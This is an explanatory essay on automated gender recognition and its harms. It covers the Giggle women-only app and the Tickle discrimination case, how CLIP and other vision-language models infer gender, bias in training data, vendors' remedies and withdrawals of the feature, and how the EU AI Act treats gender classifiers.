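A wrong label affects people more directly when a service uses it to decide whom to admit. Giggle, founded by the Australian screenwriter Sall Grover, opened in early 2020 as a social app where women could look for flatmates, discuss causes or give each other emotional support. To join, a woman had to take a selfie, which Giggle sent to Kairos, a company whose gender classifier auditors had tested in 2018. Giggle stated on its website that it had set the confidence level "at 95 per cent for a female", The Independent reported.

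Grover wanted an online space without men, and she regarded sex at birth as the only valid basis for calling someone a man or a woman. She later told the Federal Court of Australia that a large number of men had tried to join. The trial judge, Bromwich, noted that it was unclear whether she was counting trans women among them. On its website, Giggle defended the selfie check as "Bio-science, not pseudo-science like phrenology", as quoted in Xtra Magazine's *What it means for trans folks when AI ‘verifies’ our genders*. Giggle's site also said that "real girls" closely monitored the process.

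Giggle's public position on trans women changed. The company first said on its website that the app was for all girls but that trans girls would have trouble with the verification software, according to a 2020 Verge report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI. Grover later told Business Insider that she had decided to exclude trans women after trans activists began using the app, according to another report in the database. The appeal court dated the policy of excluding trans women to early in the app's history.

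Gender recognition was badly suited to enforcing that policy. In the hashtag test, the four services labelled 77% to 94% of trans women "female". They labelled 62% to 76% of trans men "male", although a rule based on sex at birth would admit them.

Kairos wasn't in that test, and a 95% threshold would have refused more people in both groups. But a classifier that responds to appearance can't sort people by their birth records, because it doesn't have them.

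Some trans women reported that Giggle's check had refused them, according to The Independent. Critics also said that it discriminated against women of colour, a claim the AI Incident Database lists from a 2022 Business Insider report. Grover rejected the claim. PinkNews' *‘Just for females’ social media app Giggle under fire* (2022) supports the criticism with a 2019 report that Kairos, the classifier, misgendered women of colour, but that report does not document Giggle turning away a particular cisgender woman.

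The audit figures still make such refusals likely. If Giggle used a version of Kairos's classifier like the one auditors tested in 2018, the check would have refused more than a fifth of women who resembled the darker-skinned parliamentarians. It would also have refused women whom Kairos labelled "female" with a score below 95. Even Kairos's later error rate for Black women, about 9%, would be a high refusal rate for an app that promised to admit women.

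Any operator of such a check has to balance refusing women against admitting men. If 1,000 women and 100 men applied to join, a check as strict and as accurate as the best one in NIST's test would refuse 100 of the women and 99 of the men. A more lenient setting would refuse fewer women but admit more men, whom someone would have to find by other means.

Grover testified, and Bromwich accepted, that Giggle had deliberately set the software below its maximum reliability so that it would err on the side of admitting people. This is compatible with the 95% figure on the website if the software offered a stricter setting. Staff then looked through the selfies that the software had accepted and removed a substantial number of those users.

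### The woman whom the software admitted

The best-documented exclusion from Giggle happened at this second step. Roxanne Tickle, a trans woman from Queensland whose birth certificate records her sex as female, joined in February 2021. The software accepted her selfie, and she read other users' posts for several months. In September or early October she found she could no longer post or comment. Bromwich concluded that someone, probably Grover, had reviewed the selfie and taken her for a man.

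Tickle wrote to ask what had gone wrong. Grover replied warmly that she would look into it herself, but after checking the selfie she blocked Tickle's number. Some of the people Hamidi and colleagues interviewed had said that a human mistake is easier to bear because they can correct the person. In this case the software's label matched Tickle's gender identity, but Tickle could not persuade Grover.

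Tickle sued, and in 2024 Justice Bromwich found that Giggle and Grover had indirectly discriminated against her by requiring users to look like cisgender women. He awarded her 10,000 Australian dollars. Both sides appealed. In *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle*, Perry, Abraham and Kennett (2026) instead found direct discrimination, both in removing Tickle and in refusing to readmit her, and doubled the award. The High Court declined Grover's appeal in September 2026, which ended the case (Watson, 2026, *High Court rejects Sall Grover appeal in long-running gender case*). The case was the first about gender identity discrimination under Australia's Sex Discrimination Act, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026).

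The two courts disagreed about whether direct discrimination required Grover to know that Tickle was transgender. Bromwich thought it did, and found no direct discrimination because Grover had taken Tickle for a man. Perry and colleagues held that knowledge wasn't necessary. The Act's definition of gender identity includes appearance, and Grover had applied Giggle's policy of excluding trans women to Tickle because of how Tickle looked.

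This reasoning could matter for automated checks, which also go by appearance. But the judges were ruling on a person's decision, and their finding depended on Giggle's policy. If a company welcomes trans women but its software refuses some of them, a court might instead treat the check as indirect discrimination, which the Act permits if the condition is reasonable in the circumstances.

Giggle also argued that the app was a special measure to promote equality between women and men. The appeal judges said this purpose doesn't excuse discrimination against transgender people. They also noted that no one had relied on the Act's general exemptions, including one for services that by their nature only one sex can use. The judgment therefore doesn't make every women-only service unlawful. Giggle had closed in August 2022, before the trial.

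### Predicted harms

Many of the more serious consequences described in the literature are predictions. One interview participant imagined detectors at the doors of public toilets in a US state that restricts which ones transgender people may use. Another feared that a government could use the software to keep transgender people out of public employment. Scheuerman and colleagues list similar possible dangers, including obstruction at airport security and violence by governments hostile to transgender people. They cite existing discrimination by officials and strangers as the reason to take these dangers seriously.

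Some of these harms would come from wrong labels. A toilet door that opened only for faces labelled "female" would shut out some trans women and some cisgender women. At the average recall in the hashtag test, it would refuse about 17 of every 1,000 women who resembled those under #woman and 127 of every 1,000 who resembled those under #transwoman. Most of the women refused would still be cisgender, because far more women are cisgender than trans.

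Other harms could occur without an error. Several participants worried about software that could expose people as transgender. A two-option classifier doesn't label anyone as transgender, but an official could compare its output with the sex on people's documents and question anyone whose documents didn't match. In the example of 100,000 people, suppose that all 1,000 transgender people still had documents showing their sex assigned at birth. The comparison would flag the 789 whom the software classified in line with their gender identity and the 2,030 cisgender people it misclassified. Nearly three-quarters of those flagged would be cisgender. A more accurate classifier would flag fewer cisgender people but expose more transgender people.

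## How image-and-language models assign gender

A vision-language model learns from images paired with text. It can assign gender without a gender field or a dataset of faces marked "male" and "female", because captions on the web already contain words such as "man", "her" and "bride". A developer can turn such a model into a gender classifier by typing two phrases. Other vision-language models describe the picture in words, and assign gender when they use a gendered noun or pronoun.

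### Classifying with a prompt

OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, is the standard example of the first type. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet, as *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes. One of CLIP's two networks converts an image into an embedding, and the other converts text into an embedding of the same length.

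Each training step used 32,768 images and their captions, which can form more than a billion image-caption pairs, but only 32,768 of those pairs match an image with its own caption. Contrastive training adjusted both networks to make the embeddings of matching pairs more similar and those of all other pairs less similar. Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

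To classify a face, the developer computes the embedding of the photograph and the embeddings of two prompts, such as "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman". The program then takes the cosine similarity between the image and each prompt, multiplies both by a scale factor s, and applies softmax:

p(man) = e^(s·cos_man) / (e^(s·cos_man) + e^(s·cos_woman))

CLIP learned its scale factor, s, during training, with an upper limit of 100. Suppose the similarities are 0.25 for "man" and 0.24 for "woman", and s is 100. The scaled values are 25 and 24, so p(man) = 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73%, and p(woman) is 27%. Without the scale factor, the same similarities would give 50.2% and 49.8%. Scaling therefore makes a difference of 0.01 look like a clear preference, and a difference of about 0.046 produces a score of 99%.

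This is the same sigmoid function that a dedicated classifier uses, with z = s(cos_man − cos_woman). A dedicated classifier learns its weights from labelled faces, while CLIP's text network produces them from the prompts. The prompts supply no counterpart to the constant b that lets a dedicated classifier move the boundary between its two labels, so CLIP's boundary is always where the two similarities are equal.

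### Accuracy on faces

Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation*, tested what the missing constant costs. They ran three versions of CLIP on 11,299 frontal faces from Adience, the collection of Flickr photographs, and averaged the embeddings of ten pairs of prompts. They also cropped the pictures to the eyes, the part of a face that often stays visible when something covers the rest. Finally, they used labelled photographs to find a better boundary. The most accurate version labelled these shares correctly:

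| Image and boundary | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Full face, equal similarity | 97.6% | 93.7% |
| Full face, adjusted boundary | 95.6% | 96.1% |
| Eyes only, equal similarity | 98.8% | 54.9% |
| Eyes only, adjusted boundary | 82.5% | 87.6% |

On full faces, CLIP was 95.5% accurate overall without any training for the task. The best dedicated classifier that the researchers list for Adience reached 97.6%, though not necessarily on the same pictures. When shown only the eyes, CLIP labelled nearly half of the women "male". It did better on women's full faces even after the researchers had shrunk them to a quarter of their size, so low resolution doesn't explain the errors. Moving the boundary between the two labels removed most of the errors on women but created new ones on men. A developer who only types two phrases has no labelled photographs for detecting or correcting the problem.

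Adience is a weak test of the gap the audits found because most of the people in it are lighter-skinned. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues also report results only for men and women as a whole. In 2021, Radford and colleagues broke down CLIP's results on the FairFace dataset by race. Accuracy ranged from 95.3% to 98.3% across men and women of seven racial groups. It was 97.1% for Black women and 95.3% for White women, so the pattern from the commercial audits didn't appear.

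CLIP's results on FairFace are encouraging, but it might not do as well on other photographs, such as the parliamentary portraits on which a dedicated classifier trained on FairFace did badly. Race is also a rough substitute for skin type, and FairFace's two gender labels can't be used to measure how often a model misgenders transgender people.

Embeddings from these models contain more information about gender than the prompts extract. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) trained small classifiers on embeddings from CLIP and similar models, and most were about 99.9% accurate on AgeDB, a set of labelled faces. Models that answer questions in words varied more. In *FaceBench* (2025), a test of how well models describe faces, accuracy on gender was 96.5% for LLaVA, 94.4% for Google's Gemini and 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a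 model gave the wrong gender or none.

### Choosing "his" or "her"

A model that describes images writes one word at a time, computing a probability for every possible next word from the image and the text so far. If "his" has a probability of 0.31 and "her" 0.29, a program that always picks the most likely word writes "his". The reader sees the sentence without a confidence score, so they can't tell whether "his" was almost certain or barely more likely than "her".

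Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, tested six models that anyone can download. They showed each model 69 pictures of men and 69 of women at work, began a sentence such as "The doctor and", and compared the probabilities of "his" and "her" as the next word. MiniCPM's error rate was 27.5 percentage points higher for women, while Phi-3.5's was 13 points higher for men. Because the groups were small, these gaps amount to 19 and 9 pictures.

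When the same models wrote free captions for 2,130 photographs of one person each, no model's error rates for men and women differed by more than two percentage points. But Xiang and colleagues counted captions with no gendered word as correct, so a model could avoid errors by writing "person". A model's caption results therefore don't predict what it will do when the sentence requires a pronoun.

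Developers often put a few sample pictures and captions into the prompt to show a model what they want. The researchers found that the gender of the people in those samples affects the output. Eight samples showing only women reversed MiniCPM's gap, making its error rate 27 percentage points higher for men. In a second test, with pictures of two people, Qwen-VL chose the wrong pronoun for 85.5% of women after eight samples of men, but for 9.7% after eight samples of women. A dedicated classifier doesn't have this weakness, because its output for one photograph doesn't depend on the others sent with it.

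### The people in LAION-400M

These models learn from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, far too many for people to check. Researchers have trained open versions of CLIP on LAION-400M, a public collection of this kind. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) automatically labelled the people in its pictures for *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*.

The researchers first ran a detector that drew a box around each person, and discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, which left about 200 million. Three vision-language models then sorted a sample of three million boxes into "female", "male", "mixed" (people of different genders) and "unclear". The researchers selected 100,000 boxes to which the models gave the same label, trained a classifier on most of them, and used it to label the whole collection.

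The classifier was 97.2% accurate on held-out boxes, but that figure measures agreement with the three models on pictures that were easy for the models. On two other datasets it scored 95% and 90%. Two people checked 648 pictures and found none in which the classifier had confused male and female, but they found that it sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing when most of the person was hidden.

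These labels identify 42% of the boxes as showing men and 35% as showing women. The share of pictures showing men is 57% higher among those with words about crime in their captions than in the collection as a whole. Among captions with a positive or negative tone, 33% of those for pictures of men are negative, compared with 21% of those for pictures of women.

To see whether such imbalances carry over into models, the researchers took more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they calculated how often captions containing it accompany pictures of women rather than men. They compared this with how much more strongly CLIP associates the word with pictures of one gender than the other. A straight-line fit explained between 57% and 71% of the variation in CLIP's associations, depending on the test pictures. For Stable Diffusion, which generates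 images from text and was trained on a similar collection, the figure was about 64%.

The study found associations between words and gender but didn't measure how many people CLIP misgenders. These associations suggest why a workplace or a uniform might affect a gender label. If most pictures captioned "nurse" show women, training can also link scrubs to the word "woman".

### Pictures that leave gender open

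Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, tested what models do when only such context is available. They used an image generator to make about 60 pictures of faceless or obscured figures for each of 15 occupations, and a person discarded any with visible signs of gender. They gave the rest to four open models: Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA and InternVL2.5.

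When the prompt was to describe what the person was doing, the two Qwen models and InternVL almost never mentioned gender. LLaVA did so more often, and called 80% of the delivery drivers male. The researchers then asked, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" and required a one-word answer. The table gives the share of figures labelled male for some of the occupations, next to women's share of those jobs in the United States:

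| Occupation | Women in the job | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pilot | 7% | 63% | 58% | 88% | 88% |
| Florist | 66% | 85% | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33% | 35% | 58% | 47% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88% | 88% | 97% | 92% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40% | 47% | 73% | 53% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12% | 20% | 40% | 12% |

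Women hold an average of 58% of the jobs across the 15 occupations, weighting each occupation equally, but the models labelled only 12% to 24% of the figures female. Occupational stereotypes can't be the whole explanation, since all four models labelled hairdressers male more often than pilots. The figures have no actual gender, so none of these answers is an error. The test shows which gender the models choose more often when the prompt excludes "I can't tell".

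One image generator produced nearly all the pictures, and the hairdressers in them may have looked more masculine than the pilots in ways the checker missed. The researchers got similar answers with real photographs, but only for construction workers and nurses.

The researchers also measured whether the models' internal values for each part of a picture were closer to words such as "father" or to words such as "mother". For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the values were closer to the female words in the middle layers, but most of that difference disappeared towards the final layers. Qwen2-VL showed a milder form of the same pattern before it was trained to follow instructions, so that training probably didn't create the lean towards "male", though it may have strengthened it.

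Clothing also affected the values. Changing a construction worker's hat to pink roughly halved the male lean, and changing a nurse's scrubs from blue to pink more than doubled the female lean. In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced internal values layer by layer and found that answers about male and female workers were generally most sensitive to changes in the language layers.

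Dedicated classifiers can also pick up clothing and background, but most of them work on a crop of the face, which removes settings such as a hairdressing salon or a cockpit. People usually give a vision-language model the whole picture, including the setting. For *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) therefore cropped each of millions of generated pictures to the person before labelling gender. This removes most of the setting but leaves clothing, such as a uniform, visible.

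### The prompt decides which categories exist

Amazon decided that Rekognition's gender field has two values, but with CLIP, as Radford and colleagues point out, "any developer can define a class and the model will provide some result". A developer could add "a photo of a person" to the two prompts in the earlier example. If the new prompt's similarity to the image were 0.26, it would get 67%, and "man" would fall from 73% to 24%, even though the photograph and its similarity to "man" were unchanged.

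Radford and colleagues had CLIP classify images of people using labels for race and gender, along with others such as "thief" and "animal". CLIP put 35.0% of children aged 3 to 9 into the crime-related or non-human categories. After the researchers added the label "child", the figure fell to 4.3%.

Adding "non-binary" to a prompt doesn't ensure that a model will use the category, so developers can't count on this to prevent misgendering. In their study of generated pictures, Girrbach and colleagues report that current models rarely treat non-binary gender as an option. They gave their own model only "female", "male" and "unclear/cannot tell" to choose from.

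A model's accuracy also depends on how the gender categories are worded. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues found that no pair of prompts was best for every model and both genders. On pictures of eyes, one version of CLIP correctly labelled fewer than 30% of women with some wordings. An auditor who tests a model with one wording therefore hasn't tested the classifier that another developer builds from the same model with different wording.

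### Describing a person without naming a gender

Radford and colleagues wrote that they did not mean their tests as an endorsement of gender classification in deployed products. OpenAI published CLIP's code and weights, so whoever downloads them decides whether to use them for that purpose.

Researchers in accessibility and AI ethics have recommended that models describe visible features, such as short hair, and leave out gender when they can't confirm it. Recent models increasingly do this, according to *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (Wan, Lin and Kreiss, 2026). To test whether such descriptions are neutral, Wan and colleagues collected 316 phrases about appearance and asked 304 people in the United States how likely someone would be to use each one to describe a woman, a man or a non-binary person. For 53% of the phrases, the ratings were significantly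 higher for one gender than for the others.

A caption that mentions "a chiseled jawline" may lead readers to picture a man almost as surely as the word "man" would. For readers who can't see the picture, the description still has an advantage over a gender label because it reports what is visible, and they can treat any conclusion about gender as their own guess.

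## Retraining, restricting or removing the feature

A vendor whose gender classifier makes mistakes can retrain it on better photographs, limit what customers do with the labels, change how the software reaches an answer, or stop selling the feature. These remedies address different errors. Better photographs may stop the software from labeling a short-haired woman "male", but they can't help a non-binary person for whom neither label is correct.

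### Retraining on balanced photographs

Researchers released FairFace in 2019 to make training data more balanced. The dataset contains 108,501 faces from Flickr, labeled by race, gender and age, and covers seven groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. The balance is only approximate. In the training set, 19% of the faces are White and 11% are Middle Eastern, and the Middle Eastern faces include more than twice as many men as women.

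In 2020, Krishnan and colleagues trained five networks on FairFace and tested them on 10,954 other pictures from the same dataset. All five were least accurate for Black women. The researchers then repeated the training with UTKFace, a smaller collection of web photographs that had labels for only four racial groups and whose training faces were 59% male. The table shows average results for the three networks with full results for both datasets. It leaves out a fourth, Inception-V4, which labelled only 56% of women correctly even after training on FairFace.

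| Group in the test | Trained on FairFace | Trained on UTKFace |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 82% | 61% |
| White women | 91% | 69% |
| Latino women | 94% | 76% |
| Black men | 89% | 86% |
| White men | 93% | 93% |

Training on FairFace improved results a great deal for women and little or not at all for men. But balancing the data did not narrow the gap between Black and White women, which was 8 points with the skewed dataset and 9 points with the balanced one.

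Krishnan and colleagues attribute the worse results with UTKFace to its imbalance. Their experiment can't establish this, because UTKFace also supplied only about an eighth as many training images as FairFace, and the test images came from FairFace. UTKFace also wasn't short of Black faces, which made up 27% of its training images, and it had slightly more Black women than White women.

The number of photographs per group doesn't explain the remaining gap either. FairFace has 6,137 training pictures of Black women and only 2,847 of Middle Eastern women, yet the same three networks labelled 94% of the Middle Eastern women correctly.

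The researchers suspected that facial structure caused the errors. They marked 68 points on each of 7,000 faces and had a program sort the faces into two clusters by the positions of those points. When they gave the program only Black faces, it put most of the women and most of the men into the same cluster. They concluded that Black men and women have similar facial structure, which may confuse classifiers. They don't report separate results for the men and women of any other group, so readers can't tell whether this similarity is unusual. In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP labelled 97% of FairFace's Black women correctly, so a model with far more training data could tell the men and women apart.

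### The vendors' updates

Commercial vendors have reduced the gap much further than Krishnan and colleagues did. IBM released a new classifier 66 days after the *Gender Shades* auditors sent it their results, and Microsoft and Face++ followed after about six months. In the August 2018 re-test, the gap between the best and worst group error rates was about half its 2017 size at IBM and about a tenth at Microsoft and Face++. Results for lighter-skinned men, the group the companies already served best, hardly changed, so the gap narrowed because the classifiers made fewer errors on the worst-served group.

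IBM and Microsoft stressed the importance of training data when they announced their updates. Neither disclosed exactly which photographs it had added or whether it had also changed the network, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from retraining on more varied faces.

An improvement on a published benchmark can also overstate the improvement on other faces. The auditors hadn't given the companies the portraits before the re-test, but their paper named the six parliaments the portraits came from, and anyone can visit those parliaments' websites. IBM assembled a similar collection for its own test. A company that trains on such portraits may teach its network to recognise those politicians, or politicians in general, without making it much better at labelling women in a shopping centre.

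A benchmark can mislead even if the vendor never trains on it. Suppose a vendor builds 20 versions of its classifier, each with a true error rate of 10% for darker-skinned women, and releases the one with the lowest error rate on the benchmark's 271 darker-skinned women. Chance alone moves each version's measured error rate by about 1.8 percentage points in either direction. If the versions make their errors independently, the best of the 20 will typically have a measured error rate between 6% and 7%, and the vendor will announce an improvement that doesn't exist. The effect is smaller in practice because real versions share many errors, but it grows with every version the vendor tries.

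Amazon's 2021 results were twice as bad for Black women in mugshots as for darker-skinned women in the parliamentary portraits. The difference is consistent with this concern, but mugshots may simply be harder to classify.

Researchers have little data they can ethically use to retrain systems to make fewer errors on transgender people. Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025) write in *Fairness Through Feedback* that the existing datasets of non-binary faces are not public, and that their makers typically took the pictures from social networks without asking the people in them. Developers could generate artificial faces, but image generators tend to produce stereotypes of non-binary people, often with purple hair.

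### Rules for customers

Amazon advises customers on how to use the labels rather than trying to lower the error rate. AWS recommends using gender predictions for aggregate statistics rather than to judge a person's identity, and advises against using them for "decisions that impact an individual's rights, privacy, or access to services". For uses that could harm the people pictured, Amazon recommended the 99% threshold that ITIF quoted.

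A customer who followed this advice would not build a door that opens only for faces labelled "female". But the advice is only a recommendation, and Rekognition returns the same result whether a program counts shoppers or locks them out. Ferreira and Valença note that Amazon's material features an Indian dating app that used Rekognition to check its members' profiles. The material doesn't show that the app rejected anyone over a gender label, but a dating service has an obvious reason to compare that label with what members say about themselves.

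Quaresmini and Zanotti propose a stricter rule that would allow gender recognition only where nobody gains or loses a service or an advantage because of the label. This would rule out selfie checks for women-only apps, and even a ticket machine that uses gender recognition to offer women a discount on 8 March.

### Correcting a count

Counting people by gender, the use Amazon recommends, can still give wrong results. IBM's 2017 classifier correctly labelled 65.3% of darker-skinned women and 88.0% of darker-skinned men. At those rates, in a crowd of 500 darker-skinned women and 500 darker-skinned men, it would label about 327 of the women and 60 of the men "female", and so report that 39% of the crowd were women instead of 50%.

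In general, if w is the true share of women and r_w and r_m are the recall for women and men, the software reports a share q:

q = w × r_w + (1 − w) × (1 − r_m)

A larger crowd brings the result closer to 39%, not to 50%, because the errors lean in one direction. The owner of the camera can undo the bias by solving the formula for w:

w = (q − (1 − r_m)) / (r_w + r_m − 1) = (0.387 − 0.120) / 0.533 ≈ 0.50

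This correction works only with recall figures for the right group. If the owner used IBM's average recall over the whole benchmark, about 80% for women and 94% for men, the corrected figure would be 45%. Even the right group's figures are uncertain, because the audit tested only 271 darker-skinned women. If true recall for women were 60% instead of 65.3%, which is within the margin of error, the corrected figure would also be 45%.

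The owner also has to know the skin types of the people in the crowd. In a crowd of lighter-skinned people, half of them women, the same software would report 47% women. A company with one shop in each neighbourhood might conclude that women avoid the first shop and move its advertising accordingly. To correct both counts, it would have to estimate its visitors' skin types by asking them or installing another classifier, which would make errors of its own.

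A strict confidence threshold can make a count less representative even when it removes every wrong label. In a hypothetical example, 300 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned women look at a screen. The threshold keeps labels for 95% of the first group but only 50% of the second, and all the labels it keeps are correct. Darker-skinned women were 25% of the women who looked but are only about 15% of those in the report. An advertiser who uses the report to see which advertisements women watch will learn mostly about lighter-skinned women. The owner could correct for this too if they knew what share of labels the threshold removes from each group. But if it removes everyone in a group, no calculation can recover what those people watched.

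### A third category

A vendor could add "non-binary" to the gender field, but most people given that label could be men or women, because few people are non-binary and many men and women look androgynous. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 people are non-binary, and that a classifier somehow identifies 80 of them from their faces. If it also labels 5% of the other 9,900 people non-binary, it will mislabel 495 men and women. Only about 14% of the people labeled non-binary would be non-binary, and the other 20 non-binary people would still be labeled as men or women.

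"Unclear" is a more accurate third value because it describes the software's result rather than the person's gender. It would help with androgynous faces, but the software would still label a non-binary person "female" if their face resembled the faces it was trained to classify as female.

### Asking people

Asking people their gender avoids inferring it from their faces, and the National Academies committee recommends asking wherever possible. This is often easy to do. Amazon's example of a suitable aggregate statistic is the percentage of female users on a social media platform. Those users have accounts, so the platform could add an optional question to their profiles, with as many answers as it likes.

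The owner of an advertising screen can survey some of the people who walk past. A random sample of 400 people gives the share of women to within about five percentage points, while IBM's classifier was off by eleven in the example above, no matter how many people it counted. Surveys have their own bias, because some people refuse to answer or are in a hurry. Each survey also costs money, whereas a camera can count every hour of the day. A company could combine the two by comparing survey answers with the software's labels for the same people, with their consent. This would give it the recall figures that the correction requires, for its own customers and lighting.

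### Letting people correct the label

Quaresmini and Zanotti propose a compromise in which the software assigns a gender label and the person can correct it. They start from ordinary conversation, where someone who uses the wrong pronoun can apologise and get it right the next time. In their design, a network labels a photograph and displays the label. The person then has five seconds to type "man", "woman" or "non-binary", and their answer replaces the software's. If they do nothing, the software treats its own label as confirmed.

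This could correct errors that retraining can't, including every error on people who call themselves non-binary, but it would miss some in practice. Someone who looks away for five seconds confirms the label without knowing it. The published procedure also ignores any word not on its list, such as "agender", and keeps the original label, although the researchers say that developers can extend the list. People also have to see the wrong label before they can correct it. Quaresmini and Zanotti acknowledge that the burden of correcting the software would fall on people who already face discrimination.

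The researchers expect the design to work mainly in phone apps. In one of their examples, an online clothes shop sends customers to the men's or women's section based on a gender label, which a trans woman could correct before the shop used it. People passing a camera above a shop door have no screen or time to respond. The researchers have built a prototype for internal use but report no test with users.

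A man could also claim to be a woman to get a benefit reserved for women. Quaresmini and Zanotti answer that their rule against using the labels to grant benefits removes the incentive.

They find it harder to explain why an app that is going to ask anyway should guess first. They largely accept that their design is slower and less automatic, but argue that fairness is worth some loss of efficiency. They also argue that users could choose to donate their photographs and corrections, which would make training data more inclusive. The fairness argument is a good reason to prefer their design to a classifier that nobody can correct, but not to a plain question, which takes the same few seconds, needs no photograph and doesn't begin by misgendering anyone.

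### Google and Microsoft withdraw the labels

In February 2020 Google replaced the labels "man" and "woman" in its Cloud Vision service with neutral ones such as "person". The service had never offered a separate gender field. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance" and that the change followed Google's principle of avoiding unfair bias. Scheuerman, whose 2019 study compared the commercial services, welcomed the decision and suggested that Google also wanted to set itself apart from its competitors.

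IBM left the facial recognition market in June 2020 and shut down its service. In June 2022, Microsoft closed its gender classifier to new customers and gave existing ones until 30 June 2023 to stop using it, according to its *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition* (2022). Its stated reason, unlike Google's, was that customers could misuse predictions of sensitive attributes to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services. Microsoft also questioned whether anyone can define emotions or read them from faces, but it applied those doubts only to emotion recognition.

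Google's reason is sound if the label means a person's gender identity, but it doesn't rule out a label for perceived gender, which appearance largely determines. Microsoft's reason applies under either definition and at any level of accuracy, because a more accurate classifier would make a system designed to exclude women more effective. This may be why Microsoft withdrew a product that had made fewer errors on darker-skinned women than any rival in the 2018 re-test.

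Along with gender, Microsoft retired its estimates of age, emotion, smiling, hair, facial hair and make-up. Detection of the face itself, glasses, head position and image quality remained open to everyone. A cosmetics advertiser who wanted to replace "female" with a label for make-up, as Scheuerman and colleagues had suggested, could no longer get that label from Microsoft. Researchers can no longer use Microsoft's service to repeat the work of Alvi and colleagues, who used it to find wrong labels in a dataset, or Bhatta and colleagues, who used it to sort mugshots by facial hair.

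Microsoft ended general sale of the capability but kept it for some "controlled accessibility scenarios", including Seeing AI, its app for blind people. The company continued to decide for itself which uses were worth the risk.

Removing the feature prevents every wrong gender label the product would have produced, including those on non-binary people, but customers can get gender labels from other sources. AWS still lists a gender field, and a developer who downloads CLIP can build a gender classifier from two typed phrases.

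### The vendors' paperwork

In 2026, Ferreira and Valença compared Amazon Rekognition, Face++ and Google's Vision AI against a catalogue of 19 good practices for gender recognition. Valença and two other researchers had compiled the catalogue from the literature in 2024 and checked it in interviews and focus groups with participants including developers and trans and non-binary people. It covers legal responsibility, ethics, social effects and inclusion. Its practices include assessing whether a system needs gender at all and publishing results for different groups.

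Ferreira and Valença audited documents and ran no photographs through the services, so their results contain no error rates. They marked a company as following a practice only if they found public evidence of it, mostly in the company's own documentation. A company would therefore fail if it tested its software carefully but published nothing, and could pass by publishing principles that it ignored.

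The auditors credited Google with questioning the need for gender labels and criticised Amazon and Face++ for keeping a two-option gender field and disclosing nothing about their training photographs. Google was an odd choice, since the audit's criteria exclude products without gender recognition. Including it shows that the auditors favoured vendors willing to drop the feature.

All three companies got credit for obtaining users' consent, but this can hardly mean the consent of everyone whose face a customer's camera captures. Shoppers in Cadillac Fairview's Canadian malls, for example, had their faces captured without their consent. None of the companies got credit for ensuring that software uses more than external characteristics to infer gender. A classifier that works from a photograph has nothing else to use, so a vendor could meet that standard only by asking people their gender or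 by no longer inferring it.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates software that sorts people by their biometric data, including images of their faces. The Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, because it includes data that can't identify anyone. Labelling a stranger's face "female" can therefore count as biometric categorisation under the Act.

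The EU AI Act bans biometric categorisation systems that infer a person's race, religious or philosophical beliefs, politics, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The list does not include sex or gender.

A second group of systems is legal but "high-risk", which brings extra duties for the companies that make and use them. It includes systems that categorise people by "sensitive or protected attributes". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) limit this phrase to the attributes that Article 9(1) of the GDPR protects, which include ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation but not gender. On this reading, the phrase doesn't cover gender classifiers, even though sex is a protected characteristic in EU equality law.

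The European Commission states that cameras that infer travellers' age and gender from their faces at a border crossing are not high-risk. They could become high-risk if the authorities used the results to assess the danger a traveller poses, because a separate rule covers risk assessment at borders. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that inferring customers' gender for personalised advertising also falls outside the high-risk rules. On this reading, the rule on biometric categorisation treats a camera that counts shoppers and a selfie check that refuses women in the same way, because it depends on which attribute the software infers.

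The guidelines are not binding, and courts may read the Act differently. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026).

The Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that a law amending the Act came into force on 27 July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, the law postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including biometric ones, to 2 December 2027.

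The postponement did not cover the duty to tell people about biometric categorisation, as the law firm VdA explains. That duty has applied since 2 August 2026. AKOS gives the example of a system that sorts people into age groups by their faces, where the operator must inform the people exposed to it. A shop that sorts its visitors by gender is in a similar position. A notice lets people know about the camera and perhaps avoid the shop, but it doesn't correct any labels.

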